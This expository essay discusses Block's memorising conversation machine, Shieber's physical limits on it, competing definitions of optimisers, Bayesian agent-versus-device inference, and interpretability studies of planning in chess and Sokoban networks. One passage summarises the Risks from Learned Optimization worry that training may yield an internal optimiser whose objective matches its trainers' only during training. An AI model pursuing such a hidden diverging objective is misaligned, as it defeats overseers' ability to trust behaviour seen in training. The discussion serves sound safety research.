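Block estimated that an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, with about 10^15 meaningful possibilities for each, so the list would have to cover 10^1500 conversations. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated how long a test a machine using such a list could pass if it had to obey the laws of physics.

English carries roughly five bits of information per word, so someone who speaks 200 words a minute produces about 16.7 bits a second. The number of possible conversations lasting *t* seconds is then about 2^(16.7*t*), which grows about 100,000-fold with every extra second. If the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each conversation and has *N* bits in all, the longest test it can pass is

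*t* = log₂ *N* / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber first calculated how much memory would fit in a universe about seven billion light years in radius, at one bit per Planck volume (a cube about 1.6 × 10^−35 metres wide). The total is about 5 × 10^183 bits, enough for 36.6 seconds of conversation. Making the universe ten times as old, and so ten times as wide, would add only 0.6 seconds. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) had earlier put the limit at less than a minute.

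Most of this memory would be too far away to use. A signal from 27 light seconds away takes 27 seconds to arrive, and a test that a memory of that radius could support would be over by then. The limit is about 27 seconds, whatever the size of the universe. The table shows how little this limit depends on the size of the machine.

| Machine | Longest test, in seconds |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, ignoring signal delays | 36.6 |
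| The largest machine whose signals arrive in time | 27.1 |
| One light second in radius | 26.2 |
| The size of the Earth | 25.2 |
| One mile in radius | 23.1 |
| One mile in radius, with a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 |

Only the last machine has a realistic storage density, and 5.6 seconds is enough for about 19 words. The 27-second limit may also be too high, because work on quantum gravity suggests that a region's storage capacity depends on its surface area, not its volume, which lowers the limit to about 18 seconds. Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the limit as "no more than a few seconds", which fits only the last row.

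These times, in seconds, assume continuous talk, so a typed conversation with pauses would last longer. Block's figures are 100 sentences an hour and 10^15 possibilities for each sentence. With those figures, the universe-sized memory would run out after 12 sentences, or about seven minutes, and the realistic machine's memory would run out before the end of its second sentence.

Block suggests several ways to reduce the storage needed, such as using only the 850 words of Basic English, storing the conversations as a branching tree to avoid repetition, or imitating a person who gets bored and rambles. But halving the information in each second of conversation only doubles the length of conversation that can be stored. To extend Shieber's 36.6 seconds to an hour, the programmers would have to cut that information about a hundredfold.

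### What the limit leaves standing

Shieber concludes that the memorising machine is not a valid objection to treating the Turing test as sufficient evidence of intelligence. Block had already replied to this kind of argument. If intelligence is the capacity to converse sensibly, then a machine that has the capacity but no intelligence should be impossible even to imagine, like a married bachelor. So Block only needs the machine to be logically possible. He also speculates that matter might turn out to be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit inside a head, but his argument does not depend on this.

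Block and Shieber can both be right, because Block is asking what intelligence is and Shieber is asking what a judge may conclude in the actual world. After an hour of sensible conversation, a judge can be sure that the other party was not reading from a complete table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people often treat Block's machine as a decisive objection to the test. The machine is a strong objection to defining intelligence by the test, but it gives very little reason to reject a pass as evidence of intelligence.

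Shieber's limit rules out only one mechanism. Block also imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and types whatever the person's fingers would have typed. He thinks this computer would not be intelligent either, but the intuition is much weaker, since a simulation of every process in a brain arguably includes the thinking.

A smaller table combined with conversational tricks is a more practical worry in short tests. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, about 200 lines of code, imitated a psychiatrist mostly by spotting keywords such as "father" and returning a stock question. According to Block, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private.

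Supporters of behavioural tests could instead add a condition about computing resources. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential growth of search, so perhaps intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without such growth. Block replies that this condition already concerns what happens inside the machine, and so is a form of psychologism. He is right, but an outsider with a clock and a limit on the machine's size can partly check the condition without opening the machine. Similarly, in Shieber's argument, the conversation rules out the lookup table only in combination with facts about how much information matter can store.

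### The bottle cap

A similar problem affects the broad definition of an optimiser as anything that reliably produces better outcomes than the baseline. In his 2018 essay *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, the AI researcher Daniel Filan objected to definitions that compare what happens with what would happen if the system were absent or did something random. He criticised Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation in bits, among others.

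Filan thinks a bottle cap obviously isn't optimising for water to stay in the bottle. The cap is a rigid object, and whoever designed it did the optimising. Yet water stays in much more reliably with the cap on than without it, so the cap would count as optimising under a test that compares those two outcomes.

He admits that the example is not decisive, because Yudkowsky can exclude anything that has a simpler description, and "a rigid object of this shape" is a simple description. His second example is his own liver, which is very complicated. Without it he would die, and his bank balance would fall. Given how the rest of his body works, the liver could also do hardly anything else that would make him much richer. It would still be absurd to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance.

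One reader suggested that the cap and the liver are at least products of optimisers, namely manufacturers and evolution. Filan agreed that this was important, but said the reader's definition would also make the Earth's crust a product of something that optimises the number of Holiday Inns, because there would be far fewer of these hotels without the crust.

The comparison can also miss real optimisers, as Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a gardener waters her tomatoes every evening, and an automatic sprinkler is set to come on if she forgets. The tomatoes would do equally well without her, so the comparison doesn't count her as an optimiser, although she is working to keep them alive.

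### Searching, converging and predicting

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues used the bottle cap to support a narrower definition, in which an optimiser searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The cap does not search, so it is not an optimiser. They were concerned that training might produce a program that does search, and whose objective matches the trainers' objective during training but not afterwards. Hubinger discussed this possibility in an interview with Filan (2021). Filan wants a definition of this kind because, ideally, somebody could apply it by reading a program's code before running it.

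It is not always clear what counts as a search. Block's machine searches its tape every time the judge speaks, but only for conversations that match the one so far. Its programmers had already searched for good replies. A program that solves an equation directly for the best design never compares alternatives, so under a strict definition it does not search, although most people would say that it optimises.

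Alex Flint's 2020 criterion for an optimising system is based on how the whole system moves, not on what is inside it. Such a system tends to reach a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A bottle cap fails the test because it will not put back a drop of water that someone takes out of the bottle. A satellite also fails, since a nudge leaves it in a new orbit. A ball in a bowl passes because it rolls back to the bottom after a nudge.

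One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (*x*² − 2)², starting from *x* = 1. If someone changes *x* to 3 while the program is running, the later steps bring it back to 1.414. But with the step size in the example, changing *x* to −3 leads to −1.414, and changing it to 100 produces ever larger numbers, so Flint's claim that this works for any number the computer can store is too strong. Even for a program a few lines long, it is worth testing which starting points lead to the target.

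Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree and counts the ball rolling downhill as a weak case. A barrier on the slope stops the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. Flint applies the criterion to the whole system and so declines to say whether the liver is the part that optimises, just as nobody asks whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This avoids Filan's puzzle but doesn't help someone who needs to know which part of a program to worry about.

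According to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, people can predict a thing's behaviour from physics and its construction, or they can take the "intentional stance" and treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The choice depends on which works better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of his examples in *Agents and Devices*. Newton's laws are the better guide to a falling stone, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For a program that plays Go well, saying that it wants to win is far easier than listing its weights.

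Filan objects that this criterion fails for anyone who has the source code and can calculate what the program will do. He understands in full detail a standard rule for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, yet still considers it an optimisation algorithm. A defender of Dennett could reply that the short description in terms of goals remains accurate even for someone who doesn't need it.

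The table applies the three criteria to five cases.

| | Internal search for a represented objective | Convergence despite disturbance | Useful to predict as goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No, spilled water stays out | No, "rigid and tightly fitting" is enough |
| Ball in a bowl | No | Yes, after any push that leaves it in the bowl | Barely, since mechanics also predicts the path |
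| Natural selection | Partly: variants and sorting, but no represented objective | Sometimes | Often, but it wrongly suggests foresight |
| Gradient descent | Yes, if following a slope counts as searching | Yes, within one valley of the error | Somewhat, but the rule is just as simple |
| Person | Yes when deliberating, less clearly in skilled action | Yes, for many goals and obstacles | Yes, usually far better than physics |

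Natural selection is the hardest to classify. If a disease killed many of a population's females, selection would push the sex ratio back towards equality, as Düsing's argument implies. This is convergence in Flint's sense, but selection does not bring back a species that has died out. Biologists make good predictions by asking what an organ is for, but someone who took the intentional stance towards bacteria might wrongly expect them to prepare for the third antibiotic while the first was killing them.

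People don't fit the internal-search criterion perfectly either. Ryle's marksman may shoot well without considering alternatives, and a definition under which he wasn't aiming at the target would be too narrow. The criterion is most useful for predicting behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, where a stored habit and a search for the best action may give different results. Someone who only wants to know whether a process will undo his interference needs Flint's criterion, which he can apply without knowing how the process works internally.

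### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's distinction into a calculation. An observer watches a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A device hypothesis is a rule that gives the next output from what has happened so far. An agent hypothesis is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. The observer works out how probable the observed behaviour is under each hypothesis and takes a weighted average over all the devices, *D*, and another over all the agents, *A*. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand,

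P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

This is the same comparison of likelihoods as on the rifle range, except that each side is a whole family of hypotheses.

One test uses a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle may be an agent, whose goal is to reach one of the balloons, or a device, which reacts only to its last move and to whether a wall, an empty cell or a particular balloon is directly in front of it. A device can face 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules it could follow. Agents may make mistakes, and devices may depart from their rules.

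The observer has to learn a device's rule from its behaviour. The first time a situation arises, the observer gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has made the same move all *n* times the situation has arisen, the probability that it will make that move again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 4), which is 40% after one occasion and about 79% after ten. Repetitive behaviour therefore soon becomes easy to explain as the work of a device.

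An agent's behaviour can be new at every step and still be easy to explain. If each step has only one best move and the agent always makes it, a route of *T* steps has a probability of 1/(*T* + 1), assuming the right goal. For 20 steps that is 1/21, compared with about one in a trillion for random moves.

The table gives the results as odds, calculated from the likelihoods or final probabilities that Orseau and colleagues report.

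| Path | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Following the walls | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

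(The figures for the wall-following path are inconsistent, and one of them implies much longer odds.) The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the perfect route to the magenta balloon, because it is longer and leads to a place that is hard to reach.

The result for the path that changes direction depends heavily on which hypotheses the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues calculated the odds of 700 trillion to 1 using agents that may switch goals. With agents that keep one goal throughout, the same path favours a device by about a trillion to 1, so an observer who left out goal-switching would be almost certain of the wrong conclusion. The choice of hypotheses also matters for the random path. That path is about 20 times more probable if all four moves are always equally likely than it is on average over devices, but the observer compares only the averages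 over devices and over agents.

A larger family of devices makes the comparison harder. If it includes every possible program, one of them works out the best way to reach a goal and then acts on it. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device by adding a description of that program. The added description has a fixed length, so the evidence for an agent eventually stops growing, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. But their scheme doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. The observed system doesn't determine how large these penalties should be. They accept this, and call the result a subjective probability that depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge.

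The method also gives Block's machine and a human talker the same score if they say the same things. The goal of talking sensibly is much shorter to describe than a table of 10^1500 conversations, so both would probably count as agents. Orseau and colleagues would accept this, because they say that a system may strongly invite the intentional stance even if it only reacts. Their example is the network that proposes moves in the go program AlphaGo, which plays at a high level without the program's usual search through possible continuations. But their calculation cannot show whether such a network carries out a search internally.

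### Plans inside trained networks

Researchers can look for the mechanism behind a network's behaviour by examining its internals. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) does this with the network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The program normally combines this network with an explicit search, but the network can also choose a move by itself in a single pass. It might do so by recognising the kind of move that tends to be good, or by working out what would happen next.

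The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues gave it a puzzle and replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly different position. Replacing the numbers for certain squares where later moves of the best line would take place was unusually disruptive to the choice of the first move. They also found components that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones.

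Their other evidence came from a probe, a simple model trained to read information from a network's internal numbers. It predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network rated a single line as best. A probe alone is weak evidence, because a network may contain information that it never uses. Replacing the numbers gave much better evidence, because it showed that information about later moves affects the choice of the first move.

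This is foresight, but it is not clearly search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because following one line of play is different from comparing several. The result also covers only selected positions, so the network may choose many of its ordinary moves without looking ahead.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues found something closer to a search in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The network had learned only from rewards and had not been given a planning procedure or a model of what its moves would do.

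The network runs through its layers several times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together these directions made up a plan, which the probes could track as the network built and revised it. When the researchers changed the network's internal numbers to represent a different plan, the player's behaviour changed too, so the plan influenced the moves.

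The network also solves more levels when given extra time to compute before it acts, and this ability appeared during training at about the same time as the plans. A table of stored answers would not benefit from extra time. Bush and colleagues think the process resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from their destinations at once, extending several parts of the plan in parallel.

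Looking inside these networks settles whether they plan, which their moves alone could not, because a large enough collection of rules of thumb could have produced the same moves. But the method is better at finding plans than at ruling them out. The probes for the Sokoban network worked because someone correctly guessed that it would store directions square by square, and the same probes could miss plans that a network stored in some other form.
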